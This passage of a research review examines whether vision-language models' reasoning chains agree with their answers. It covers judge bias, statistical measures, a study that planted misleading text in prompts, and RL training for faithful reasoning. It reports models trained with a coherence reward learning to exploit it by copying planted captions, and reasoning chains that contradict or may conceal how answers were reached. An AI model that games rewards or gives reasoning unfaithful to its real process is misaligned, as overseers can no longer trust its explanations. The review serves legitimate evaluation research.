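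Cao and colleagues also used one judge throughout. From the 3B to the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, the share of inconsistent responses fell on all five of their benchmarks. It fell from 33% to 16% on one set of visual puzzles, but only from 10% to 8% on a test of visual perception. This comparison is the most relevant because it uses the same family of models and asks nearly the same question about how the reasoning relates to the answer. However, it doesn't include the 32B model, and Cao and colleagues tested their models after training that Xue and colleagues' models did not have.

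Two studies also found evidence of leniency. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 21 models as judges of solutions and found that larger models rejected fewer correct solutions but often accepted more wrong ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models judging answers to medical questions accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models'.

Both explanations are probably partly true. To separate them, each of the three Qwen models could judge the responses of all three. Better reasoning chains would be the more likely explanation if every judge passed the 32B model's responses more often, and leniency would be more likely if the 32B judge passed more responses from all three models.

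### How far to trust the flat sensitivity

The formula for $d'$ assumes that the impressions for correct and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau call this assumption "highly problematic" when people judge their own answers, because the curves usually differ in width and shape. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) used the probability a model assigned to its answer as the impression, and found unequal widths in three text models answering trivia questions. The curve for wrong answers was $s$ times as wide as the curve for correct answers, with $s$ between 0.52 and 0.84.

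A version of sensitivity that allows for this is

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl(z(H) - s\,z(F)\bigr).$$

Sensitivity would rise from 0.82 in the 3B model to 0.96 in the 32B model if $s = 0.84$, and from 0.77 to 1.16 if $s = 0.52$. Nobody knows the right value of $s$ for these models, so the 32B model may be the better judge after all.

The yes-or-no labels can't settle this because they give only one pair of rates per model. Fleming and Lau recommend the measure meta-$d'$, which compares a judge's sensitivity with its performance on the original task. But meta-$d'$ requires the original task to be a choice between two alternatives, as *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) points out, and more than 80% of ReMindView-Bench's questions have three or four options. A graded score would be easier to use. Park and colleagues recorded the probability that a model gave to "yes" over "no",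 which let them measure how well it separated right answers from wrong ones at every threshold. Qwen2.5-VL's weights are public, so Xue and colleagues could have done the same with "Consistent" and "Inconsistent".

### Lucky answers and easy questions

Another difficulty is that these models are barely better than chance. Fleming and Lau describe the extreme case of someone who guesses every answer. This person is right only by luck, so nothing about the correct answers could distinguish them from the wrong ones.

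The 3B model is close to that case. Suppose it answers some questions reliably and picks at random on the rest, with a 30.9% chance of being right on each guess. To reach 32.2% accuracy, it would have to answer about 19 questions in 1,000 reliably and get 303 of the others right by luck. A lucky guess should pass the check about as often as an unlucky one, which is 32.5% of the time. Even if all 19 reliable answers passed, only about 36% of the correct answers would pass, compared with the published figure of 64.8%.

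So the assumption that each answer is either known or guessed must be wrong, at least for the responses in the sample. If Xue and colleagues picked easier questions, fewer of the correct answers would be luck. The model may also be reliably right on some kinds of question and reliably wrong on others, which would put its average near chance. The accuracy table shows some sign of this. On object-centric sets, the 3B model scored 36.5% on questions that keep the camera's viewpoint, where chance is 31.6%. On questions that require imagining a change of position, it scored 28.2%, below the 31.2% chance level.

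A mixture like this could produce a gap in pass rates even if the check couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one on any given kind of question. In this invented example, there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions:

| Questions | Accuracy | Pass rate, whether right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 80% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% |

Most of the correct answers come from easy questions, where most chains pass. Overall, 67.5% of correct answers pass and 46.7% of wrong ones do, a gap of 21 points that comes entirely from question difficulty. Someone could use such a check to decide which kinds of question to trust the model on, but not to find its mistakes among questions of the same kind. Fleming and Lau's methods assume that difficulty is roughly constant, whereas ReMindView-Bench mixes 22 question templates. Separate consistency scores for each template would show how much of the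 real gap remains within templates.

### Three sizes of one family, without error bars

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urges researchers to report standard errors for language model tests and to adjust them when questions come in related groups. Xue and colleagues report no standard errors, but we can still work out which patterns would be distinguishable from sampling noise at different sample sizes.

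If each model judged 660 responses, half of them correct, the difference between the 3B and 32B models' gaps would have a margin of error of about ±10 points. The observed difference is 2.9 points, and distinguishing a difference that small from zero would take roughly 7,600 responses per model. The margin of error on the change in $d'$ would be about ±0.3, so even if the curves have equal width, sensitivity could have risen or fallen moderately.

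The change in the criterion is much more certain. It is 0.58 from the smallest model to the largest, which exceeds the margin of error for both 660 responses (0.14) and 100 responses (0.37).

However, more responses wouldn't show whether the trend holds outside the Qwen family. In another family, sensitivity might increase with model size, or the criterion might not change.

### Human ratings in a different task

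Human judgments show the same asymmetry between the two labels. In *VisionReasoner*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model, starting from Qwen2.5-VL, to mark the objects in an image that a written instruction describes. Three experts then rated 200 of its reasoning chains. For "answer consistency", they judged whether the objects and information in the chain matched the final output.

The quality score for each output is the area it shares with the correct region divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

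| Overlap score | Responses | Answer consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 26 | 46.2% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 29 | 93.1% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 35 | 91.4% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 110 | 100% |

Overall, 90.5% of the chains were consistent with their outputs. The experts also rated whether each chain described the image accurately, and all did except six in the lowest band.

Almost all of the difference in consistency is between the worst outputs and the rest, so consistency does not rise steadily with quality. If an overlap of at least 0.5 counts as correct, 142 of 145 correct outputs had consistent chains, and so did 39 of 55 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio for a correct output is 1.38 given a consistent rating and 0.07 given an inconsistent one. As with the 32B model, a consistent rating is only weak evidence that the output is correct, but an inconsistent rating is much stronger evidence of an error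 here than it was for that model. The 0.07 figure is imprecise because only 19 chains were inconsistent.

The experts' ratings avoid the problem of a model judging itself, but consistency is more closely tied to correctness in this task than in a multiple-choice question. If the chain names the right mug and the model then marks the lamp beside it, the output is both wrong and inconsistent with the chain. In ReMindView-Bench, the typical mistake is more likely to be in the chain, which might place a camera on the wrong side of the table and lead to an answer that follows from that error. How good the output looked may also have affected the experts' ratings, especially if they could see the correct region.

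## Whether a model can judge its own reasoning

The experts who rated VisionReasoner's chains had not written them. In self-consistency prompting, the judge is the model that wrote the response, so the scores rest on the assumption that the author of a response can audit it. This could go wrong in three ways:

- The model may approve a response because it resembles what the model would write anyway.
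- It may make the same mistake when judging the response as it made when writing it.
- It may ignore the chain, answer the question again from the images, and output "Inconsistent" if its new answer is different. The label then really means "I now think the answer is wrong".

Re-answering is the most worrying possibility for the published scores, because it could link consistency to correctness without measuring coherence at all.

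### Early tests of self-knowledge

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict their own output. They had four sizes of GPT-3 continue passages from 400 new Wikipedia articles and the opening lines of 400 everyday conversations. They then gave each model the same text again with five possible continuations: its own, three by the other models, and the original. The model had to pick the one it would write. Chen and colleagues call this ability hypothetical consistency. The three smaller models did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, and the largest, davinci-003, scored between 26% and 37%.

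So having written a text did little to help these models recognise it. The re-check prompt supplies the text, so the model doesn't need to recognise it. Chen and colleagues' test of compositional consistency is closer to the re-check, because it compares a step with a result. A model evaluates an expression such as (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), and also each part separately. The researchers then replace one part with the model's own answer, giving 6 + (6 / 2), and ask again. The model is consistent if it got the part right and its two answers for the whole expression agree. GPT-4 and davinci-003 did best, but on arithmetic both were consistent less than half the time. In 90% of the inconsistent cases, the model got the part right but gave two different totals.

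These models are long out of date, but the ones that were correct more often were also consistent more often. This is partly because the definition of consistency requires a correct answer for the part, and any measure with such a requirement can track correctness for the same reason.

### A preference for familiar text

Several studies have found that models rate their own writing too highly. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs write captions for 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions. A model might score its own captions highly because they are good, so the researchers adjusted the scores. They first put every judge's scores on a common scale to correct for generous judges, then standardised the scores each writer received to correct for good writers. After these adjustments, a positive score for a model's own captions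 means that it rated them more favourably than the other judges did.

All 12 models had positive numbers, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the three models in the self-consistency experiment. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest, 3.02, close to the maximum possible with 12 judges. Some models also favoured others from the same family, so using the 32B Qwen model to judge the 7B model's responses might not remove the bias.

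The bias may not carry over from captions to reasoning chains, or to a judge that is looking for contradictions. If it does, its simplest form would raise the pass rates of correct and wrong answers alike. That could contribute to the shift in criterion with model size, but not to the gap between correct and wrong answers.

A subtler form of self-preference could lead a model to pass more correct answers than wrong ones without comparing any chain of reasoning with its answer. Koyama and colleagues suggest that models favour their own text because they assign it a high probability. In a separate analysis, Xue and colleagues found that their models' chains had lower entropy when the answer was correct, meaning that the model had fewer likely options at each word. Those chains were therefore probably more predictable to the model that wrote them, and a judge that favoured predictable text would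 pass them more often.

### The same mistake twice

Suppose a model's reasoning about a stool ends with "the stool is on the far side of the table from the first camera", but the model answers "C. front". If it confused the far side with the front when it answered, it may well make the same mistake when it judges the response, and accept it even though the reasoning contradicts the answer.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* offers evidence of shared mistakes in text models by comparing how well they judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. It measures verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the solver's overall accuracy. Gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged those from other families. The more a solver's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more wrong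 answers the judge accepted. These judges were deciding whether an answer was correct, but a judge that misreads a spatial phrase would have the same trouble deciding whether reasoning supports an answer.

A model may also be able to recognise a mistake and still leave it alone because it appears in its own output. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two problems by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Everything else stayed the same. Tsui defines the blind spot as

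$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 20% of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 75%, because 20% is 75% lower than 80%. The average across 14 models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5%, but models varied a lot. On very easy questions, the blind spot was 83% for Llama-3.1-8B and 18% for Qwen2.5-7B.

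This problem may not affect the re-check much, because Xue and colleagues' prompt lists the chain and answer as input data, which resembles the condition where the error comes from the user. But moving errors into the user's text did not help much with mistakes that models had made naturally. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors this way, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognize the rest.

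Shared mistakes could help explain why 54.2% of the 32B model's wrong answers passed. They don't explain why correct answers passed more often.

### Answering the question again

That could be because the judge answers the question itself. It has the images and the question, and the prompt doesn't forbid solving it. A judge could output "Consistent" whenever its own answer matches the model's, without ever reading the chain.

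We can work out the scores this judge would produce for the 3B model. About half of the answers in its sample seem to have been correct. Suppose that it knows some answers and guesses the rest, with the benchmark's 30.9% chance of being right. To get 500 of 1,000 questions right, it would have to know 276 answers and get another 224 by luck. On the second attempt, it repeats all the answers it knows and matches about 31% of its earlier guesses:

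- Correct answers labeled "Consistent": (276 + 69) / 500 = 69%
- Wrong answers labeled "Consistent": about 31%

The published figures are 64.8% and 32.5%. A judge that ignores the reasoning would come close to both.

This doesn't show that the 3B model works this way. The calculation holds only if the sampled questions were easier than the benchmark as a whole, since lucky guesses would otherwise almost close the gap. The 32B model would also have to repeat its wrong answers 54% of the time, which is possible if it makes the same viewpoint mistake on every attempt. But the scores alone can't rule out a judge whose verdicts don't depend on coherence.

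There is some direct evidence that VLMs answer a question again when asked to judge responses to it. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had five VLMs write four or eight responses to questions about geometry and other visual mathematics. Each model then chose the best of its own responses, with or without the image. On the geometry questions, VLAA-Thinker-3B got 44.2% right with a single response, but only 27.5% when it chose among four. Wu and colleagues attribute drops like this to the model's tendency to redo the question even when prompted to choose a response.

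Wu and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that models judge better without images. Accuracy is higher without the image in ten comparisons, higher with it in nine, and tied in one, and many of the differences are too small to distinguish from noise. VLAA-Thinker-3B scored only 31.6% without the image, so removing images may not be enough to stop a model from redoing a question. Simple majority voting beat both kinds of self-judging in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

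Xue and colleagues' judge has to output its label at once. It can't write out where four cameras stood, so any new answer would be a quick impression. This is an objection to the re-answering explanation, but even a quick impression of what is true can distort a judgment about what follows. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave models short arguments and asked whether each was valid. One argument was valid but had a false conclusion: "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats."

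The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only model, called an argument valid when it answered without written reasoning.

| Argument | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 32.5% | 2.0% |

On average, a true conclusion raised the rate of "valid" verdicts by 34.8 points, slightly more than the roughly 30-point gap in consistency scores between correct and wrong answers. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model can recognize that dogs aren't cats but often can't determine where the stool is. With written reasoning, the effect fell to 9.6 points, which is another reason to doubt Xue and colleagues' ban on explanations. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that the model has similar internal representations of validity and truth. Pushing its activations in the direction associated with truth changed its verdicts on validity.

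General knowledge could have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues describe VLMs rejecting misleading reasoning without checking the image, for example because kites usually fly high.

### How much the judge uses the images

To re-answer from the images, the judge has to use them, and models often neglect images after a lot of text. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (Jian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that visual reasoning models' attention to the image fell to between 20% and 30% of its initial level after they had written about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ability to assess claims about an image fell towards chance as its reasoning went on. In the re-check, a three-phase chain comes between the images and the label, but the model reads that chain instead of writing it, so the decline may be smaller.

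However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B can use images when it judges claims. In *M2-Verify* (2026), where models check scientific claims against text and images, its score on general science fell from 68.1% to 52.2% without the images. Whether it also uses images in the re-check is unknown.

### Where self-checking works

Self-checks do find errors under some conditions. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, noticed that a VLM may mention a potted plant in a long caption and then answer "No" when asked whether the image contains one. They split captions into single facts and asked the model a short yes-or-no question about each. They then checked 100 of the answers by hand for each of two models. These are the shares that were right for LLaVA-v1.5-7B:

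| Kind of fact | "No" answers | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object exists | 94% | 97% |
| Attributes, such as color | 80% | 82% |
| Relations between objects | 77% | 74% |

Han and colleagues used the disagreements to rank the model's captions and trained it to prefer the ones with fewer contradicted facts. The model's hallucination rate on the AMBER benchmark fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. No human or stronger model had to label the training data.

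The method probably works because each question is easier than the original task. The model checks one fact against the image and doesn't have to assess a long piece of its own writing. Its answers were least reliable for relations between objects, which are what ReMindView-Bench tests. The check measures grounding, so its success doesn't show that models can judge coherence.

A better argument that models can judge their own reasoning is that checking whether reasoning supports an answer is often easier than finding the answer. Working out that the stool is behind the table takes two views and a change of perspective, but it's easy to see that "So the stool is behind the table" doesn't support "C. front". *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found the largest gains from verification on tasks such as Sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. It also found that Qwen2.5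 models got some benefit from checking themselves, while newer Qwen3 models got almost none because they already checked their work in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Qwen2.5.

Letting the model write more also seems to help, but the re-check doesn't allow this. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and that models trained for long reasoning had little or no blind spot.

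### A control experiment

To separate these explanations, researchers could change the answers attached to existing chains. They would select chains that clearly point to one option and show each with either that option or a different one. The correct label is then known in advance, without human raters. In the stool example, where "D. behind" is the right answer, there are four combinations:

| Chain points to | Answer shown | Label if the judge checks coherence | Label if the judge re-answers correctly |
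|---|---|---|---|
| D. behind | D. behind | Consistent | Consistent |
| D. behind | C. front | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| C. front | C. front | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| C. front | D. behind | Inconsistent | Consistent |

Pairing a good chain with a wrong answer gives a miss rate, the share of these mismatches that the judge labels "Consistent". A low miss rate wouldn't prove that the judge reads the chain, because a judge that re-answers the question would catch these mismatches too. Pairing a bad chain with the right answer is more revealing, because a judge that measures coherence should reject the response even though its answer is correct.

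The model that wrote the chain and a model from another family would each judge every pair, with and without the images. The versions without images should also omit the question, since a model could otherwise try to re-answer it from the text. Coherence labels should hardly change, because the chain and answer contain everything needed to judge coherence. If the gap between correct and wrong answers shrank sharply, the original gap probably came from re-answering or from checking the chain against the images.

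Both models should also judge chains written by a third model. A judge that favours its own text would miss more mismatches in its own chains than in the third model's. A judge that confuses "far side" with "front" would miss that kind of mismatch whichever model wrote the chain. With 200 pairs for each combination of judge and writer, the margin of error on each rate would be about seven percentage points.

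The outside judge could also be wrong. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well three leading language models judge whether steps in a solution follow from earlier ones. No model was best at every task, and all three overrated how complete the reasoning was. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that fluent reasoning leads weak judges to accept wrong answers, and that polished but misleading chains can fool strong judges as well. The experiment would also measure the outside judge's errors, because the swapped answers determine the correct labels.

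A further condition could add an instruction from the judge prompt in *CALM* (2026), a study of shortened mathematical reasoning. That prompt tells the judge not to solve the problem itself or grade the chain against its own answer. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that some models would do so anyway, but the instruction adds only a sentence to the prompt.

Nobody appears to have run the full experiment. Xue and colleagues report no outside judge for coherence, no version without images and no swapped answers. Wu and colleagues withheld images, but their models chose the best of several responses. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares self-judges with outside judges, but only on whether text models' solutions are correct. The experiment would take little work, since swapping an answer means editing one line.

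## Outside judges and misleading prompts: the Apple study

Zhao and colleagues at Apple added false statements to many of the prompts they gave vision-language models, then used a judge that couldn't see the images to assess the responses. Without the images, the judge had little chance of answering the questions itself. The models that kept their accuracy best also gave answers that contradicted their own reasoning most often.

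### What the judge has to decide

The judge is Qwen3-32B, a text-only model. It receives the question, the reasoning chain and the final answer, and outputs "yes" if the chain's last conclusion matches the answer. It is prompted to ignore whether the answer is correct. Earlier steps in the chain may support a different answer, because only the last conclusion counts.

In one example, a model has to count the curtains in a picture of a bedroom. In its chain, the model concludes that there is only one curtain, but it then answers "C", which stands for two. Two is correct, but the judge outputs "no". In another example, the model concludes in its chain that a bus is closer to a traffic cone than a trailer is, and it answers "bus". That is wrong, and the judge outputs "yes".

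Xue and colleagues' judge also had to decide whether the reasoning supported the answer. Qwen3-32B has an easier task, because it only has to find the last conclusion and compare it with a letter, and it can reason before judging. But this simpler check lets bad arguments pass, such as the "Missed turn" response about the armchair.

Under the prompt's rules, a response with no reasoning chain counts as consistent, so a model could get a perfect score by never writing any reasoning.

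### Agreement between judges

Zhao and colleagues had two more judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-70B, label the same responses. All three judges' labels matched on 89.2% to 94.2% of the examples, depending on the dataset.

Percentages like these can look better than they are. If two judges each output "consistent" for a random 90% of responses, they will agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this:

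$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the judges assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two judges, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to three or more. For the three models, Fleiss' kappa was between 0.81 and 0.88.

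Chance can't explain values that high, but a shared mistake could. Suppose all three judges passed any response whose answer appeared somewhere in the chain. They would agree every time, giving a kappa of 1, but would wrongly pass every chain that rejects option C before the model answers "C". These three judges also share a prompt, so a bad rule in it would mislead them all.

A comparison with people is better evidence. Eight annotators labeled 600 responses from two of the tested models, with three annotators for each response. They were unanimous on 554. This is how the majority vote compares with Qwen3-32B's labels:

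| Majority vote | Judge: consistent | Judge: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 384 | 41 |
| Inconsistent | 8 | 167 |

The judge agreed with the majority on 551 responses, or 91.8%. The annotators passed 70.8% of the responses and the judge passed 65.3%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.708 × 0.653 + 0.292 × 0.347, or 56.4%. That gives a kappa of 0.81.

Measured against the annotators' labels, the judge was right about 98% of the responses it labeled "consistent" but only about 80% of those it labeled "inconsistent". Zhao and colleagues conclude that their figures may slightly understate coherence, which seems right for the totals. Comparisons between models are less certain, because the paper doesn't break these errors down by model or by whether the answer was correct. If the judge misreads one model's style more often, that model will look less coherent than it is.

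### The models and the misleading prompts

Developers trained all five main models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. SpaceR and Video-R1 learned largely from questions about videos. Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker first learned from long written chains of reasoning, and ViGoRL-Spatial learned to tie its reasoning to coordinates in the image. Because the five share a starting model, differences between them come from their later training.

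The questions come from 3DSRBench, CV-Bench, WhatsUp and two parts of Spatial-MM. They cover counting, distance, direction and position, mostly in single images, so they rarely require the matching between views that ReMindView-Bench tests. Some are also much easier. With normal prompts, the five models got 94% to 98% right on WhatsUp, but only 53% to 58% on 3DSRBench.

Zhao and colleagues asked each question under four main conditions. For a question about where a cat is relative to a sofa, they randomly chose "left" as the wrong option.

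- **Normal prompt:** The model gets the image and the question.
- **Suppressed reasoning:** The researchers fill in the chain with a stock phrase that has no content, so the model goes straight to its answer.
- **Misleading caption:** A sentence before the question states that the cat is to the left of the sofa.
- **Misleading start:** The researchers write the first sentences of the model's chain, including the claim that the cat is to the left, and the model continues from there.

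They also tried hedged versions, with "but I could be wrong" after the caption or "but I think" after the planted reasoning.

Suppressing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which rose in 12 of 25 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The changes were all smaller than 2.3 points, except for gains of more than five points for SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial on a set of only about 310 questions. According to the paper's text, Video-R1 and Vision-R1 changed the most and ViGoRL-Spatial hardly changed, but in its table ViGoRL-Spatial changed the most on average and Video-R1 the least.

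The misleading text lowered accuracy far more, though the drop was much smaller for some models than for others. Hedges recovered part of the lost accuracy. The effect depended on the content of the added text, since the caption "This is an image." left accuracy almost unchanged and true captions raised it. Letting the models answer "I'm not sure" didn't solve the problem either; with a misleading start, they chose that option between 0.7% and 8.4% of the time on average.

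### Right answers that contradict the chain

In another example, SpaceR has to locate some yellow apples. The planted reasoning puts them at the top of the image. SpaceR continues this reasoning and concludes that the apples are "at the top", but then answers "bottom right", which is correct.

The study's central result comes from responses like this one. When given a misleading start, models often reached correct answers that contradicted their reasoning chains, and the models that kept their accuracy best had the most incoherent responses. These models were also the least coherent with normal prompts, so the planted text can't fully explain their incoherence.

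*Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), which accompanies a workshop version of the paper, sorts the models into two groups. SpaceR, ViGoRL-Spatial and Video-R1 are "stubborn experts" that tend to answer correctly regardless of what their chain of thought concludes. VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 more often follow the planted reasoning and answer incorrectly.

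The grouping rests partly on how well a model's confidence under the normal prompt predicts whether it will withstand a misleading start. The score is the chance that the model initially gave the correct letter a higher probability on a question it gets right despite the planted text than on one it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The stubborn models scored between 0.81 and 0.95, and the other two scored 0.61 and 0.64. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could help filter out the stubborn models' errors, but this score can't be calculated without knowing the correct letter. A version based only on how concentrated the probabilities are can be, and it scored between 0.75 and 0.81 for those models.

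The paper shows each model's consistency in bar charts without printing the percentages, so the exact differences are hard to determine. It does report that when captions were misleading, roughly 10% to 15% of outputs were correct but incoherent. Of the responses that people labeled, 29% were incoherent. These responses came from SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, and most had misleading starts.

### Why coherence can point the wrong way

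If a chain ends with a wrong conclusion, the answer can be right only if it doesn't match that conclusion. So when misleading text leads most chains to the wrong conclusion, failing a coherence check can be a sign that the answer is right.

In an invented example with 100 two-option questions, planted reasoning leads two models to the wrong conclusion on 80. The obedient model departs from its conclusion 5% of the time, whether the conclusion is right or wrong. The stubborn model departs from 5% of its right conclusions and 60% of its wrong ones.

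| Result | Obedient model | Stubborn model |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent and correct | 19 | 19 |
| Coherent and wrong | 76 | 32 |
| Incoherent and correct | 4 | 48 |
| Incoherent and wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 23% | 67% |
| Consistency score | 95% | 51% |

Choosing between these models by consistency score would mean picking the one that is usually wrong. The labels on single answers would also mislead, because the stubborn model is right 37% of the time when its answer matches its chain of reasoning and 98% of the time when it doesn't.

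Zhao and colleagues also planted correct reasoning, and the pattern reversed. Accuracy rose, and when the models still answered wrongly, the answer often contradicted the reasoning. Whether a failed check counts for or against an answer therefore depends on how often the reasoning reaches the right conclusion, which a user who doesn't know the answers can't easily find out.

These results are compatible with the gap found by Xue and colleagues, who compared correct and wrong answers from the same model, with chains nobody had tampered with. But they undermine the idea that a more reliable model will also be more coherent. Accuracy and consistency rose together across the three Qwen sizes, whereas the most robust of these five 7B models were the least coherent. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but one clear exception is enough to show that a consistency score can't be used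 to measure reliability.

Coherence still matters to anyone who reads the chain. SpaceR's answer about the apples is right, but a person who relied on its explanation would look for them in the wrong place. A better response would correct the planted claim in the reasoning and then answer, and the judge would pass it. Vision-R1 does this in an example about a boat and some potted plants, although it quotes an image description that it appears to have made up to do so.

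Misleading captions produced fewer incoherent responses than misleading starts did. Most of the wrong answers agreed with their chains because the chains were themselves based on the caption. A coherence check would pass nearly all of these errors.

A model's resistance to planted reasoning also seems to depend on the task. In another experiment, the models drew a box around an object described by a phrase, and the planted reasoning put the object on the wrong side of the image. SpaceR's average overlap with the correct box fell by 80%, compared with 22% for VLAA-Thinker, 19% for Video-R1 and 11% for Vision-R1. SpaceR was therefore the easiest to mislead on this task, although it had resisted planted reasoning on multiple-choice questions. Zhao and colleagues did not measure coherence in this task.

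### The closed models

The study also tested four models whose weights are not public: o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. They lost less accuracy than the open models when the text was misleading, and their answers matched their reasoning much more often. Evidently, a model can resist misleading text without giving an answer that contradicts its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the four, was the most accurate and the most robust.

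It is harder to say how much better the closed models are, because the researchers had less control over them. They could write the first words of an open model's chain themselves, but with a closed model they had to put the misleading reasoning in the prompt and insist that the model continue from it. That probably makes the test easier, since the models in Tsui's experiments corrected errors more readily in the user's message than in their own replies.

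The closed models also do some of their reasoning in text that the companies don't fully disclose, and the judge saw only the chain in the visible response. If a model has already reached an answer before writing that chain, it can easily write one that leads to the answer, and the response will look coherent regardless of the earlier reasoning.

Coherent reasoning didn't always lead these models to the right answer either. One prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that an image contained zero bananas and asked how many there were. The model counted four, considered whether to go by the image or the user's statement, treated the statement as a premise, and answered "0". The answer follows from the chain of reasoning, which also describes the image accurately.

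### What training did to coherence

To see how incoherence develops, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Responses in the required format earned 1 point if the answer was correct and 0.1 if it was wrong. The reward did not depend on whether the chain agreed with the answer.

The Apple study compared three sets of training data. The first had 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions. The second added about 2,100 geometry problems, in the hope that training on a subject where careful reasoning matters would keep the model's reasoning chains faithful. The third also added a caption or the start of a reasoning chain to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. Half of these additions were true and half were false, so that the model couldn't learn to treat them all as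 false.

Accuracy rose during training, even with misleading prompts. Coherence generally declined, even with normal prompts, so a growing share of the correct answers contradicted their chains. The geometry problems improved accuracy but didn't stop the decline in coherence. The planted text made the model much more robust to misleading captions and somewhat more robust to misleading starts, but coherence still declined.

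Zhao and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed sometimes changed the results more than changing the data did. Small differences in results between the three datasets therefore mean little.

A further run rewarded coherence as well, giving credit for a correct answer only if Qwen3 judged that the reasoning chain agreed with it. Accuracy and coherence no longer diverged, but the model tended to rely too heavily on misleading text.

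Combining this reward with the planted text gave worse results, and training often collapsed. In one example, a false caption describes the food between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates as celery sticks. The model trained on planted text alone writes its own description of the image and correctly answers "carrot sticks". The model trained with both writes one sentence repeating the caption and answers "celery sticks", so its chain agrees perfectly with its wrong answer.

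Zhao and colleagues think the reward encouraged copying. A model that accepts every planted statement will be right on half of those questions, and its reasoning will always match its answer. To do better, it would have to tell true statements from false ones, which they suspect the starting model couldn't do. In a plain-language summary for the ICML machine learning conference, they describe the danger as models learning "to exploit the reward" instead of improving their visual reasoning.

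The scores may also be unreliable because Qwen3 both supplied the reward and measured the result. The trained model could have learned to satisfy Qwen3 in ways that a person would not accept. The 600 human-labeled responses don't rule this out, because none of them came from the models trained in these runs. If the reward used the same prompt as the evaluation, a response with no reasoning chain would have counted as consistent. In one example of the collapse, the model writes no reasoning of its own and answers "right" to a yes-or-no question.

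## Consistency during training: the Faithful GRPO study

The Apple study's attempt to reward coherence left its model too likely to accept misleading text. Kancheti and colleagues had more success training the same starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to give answers that agree with its reasoning chains, and its accuracy also rose slightly. But once training brings the consistency score close to 100%, the score barely helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

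### How a reward for the answer treats the chain

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses questions whose answers a program can check, so nobody has to label the reasoning. The model writes a response, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to do this. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and response $i$ earns a reward $r_i$. GRPO then works out how each response did relative to its group, which is called its advantage:

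$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

For each token $t$ of the response, training tries to increase

$$\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\bigr).$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated the response. An update makes tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the clip limits the size of the change. The advantage has no subscript $t$, so it is the same for every token in a response, whether the token belongs to the chain or the answer.

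Kancheti and colleagues' basic reward is half a point for the required format and half a point for a correct answer. Suppose the model writes four well-formatted responses to the question about the stool, which is behind the table:

| Chain concludes | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | Behind | 1 | +1 |
| Front | Behind | 1 | +1 |
| Front | Front | 0.5 | −1 |
| Behind | Front | 0.5 | −1 |

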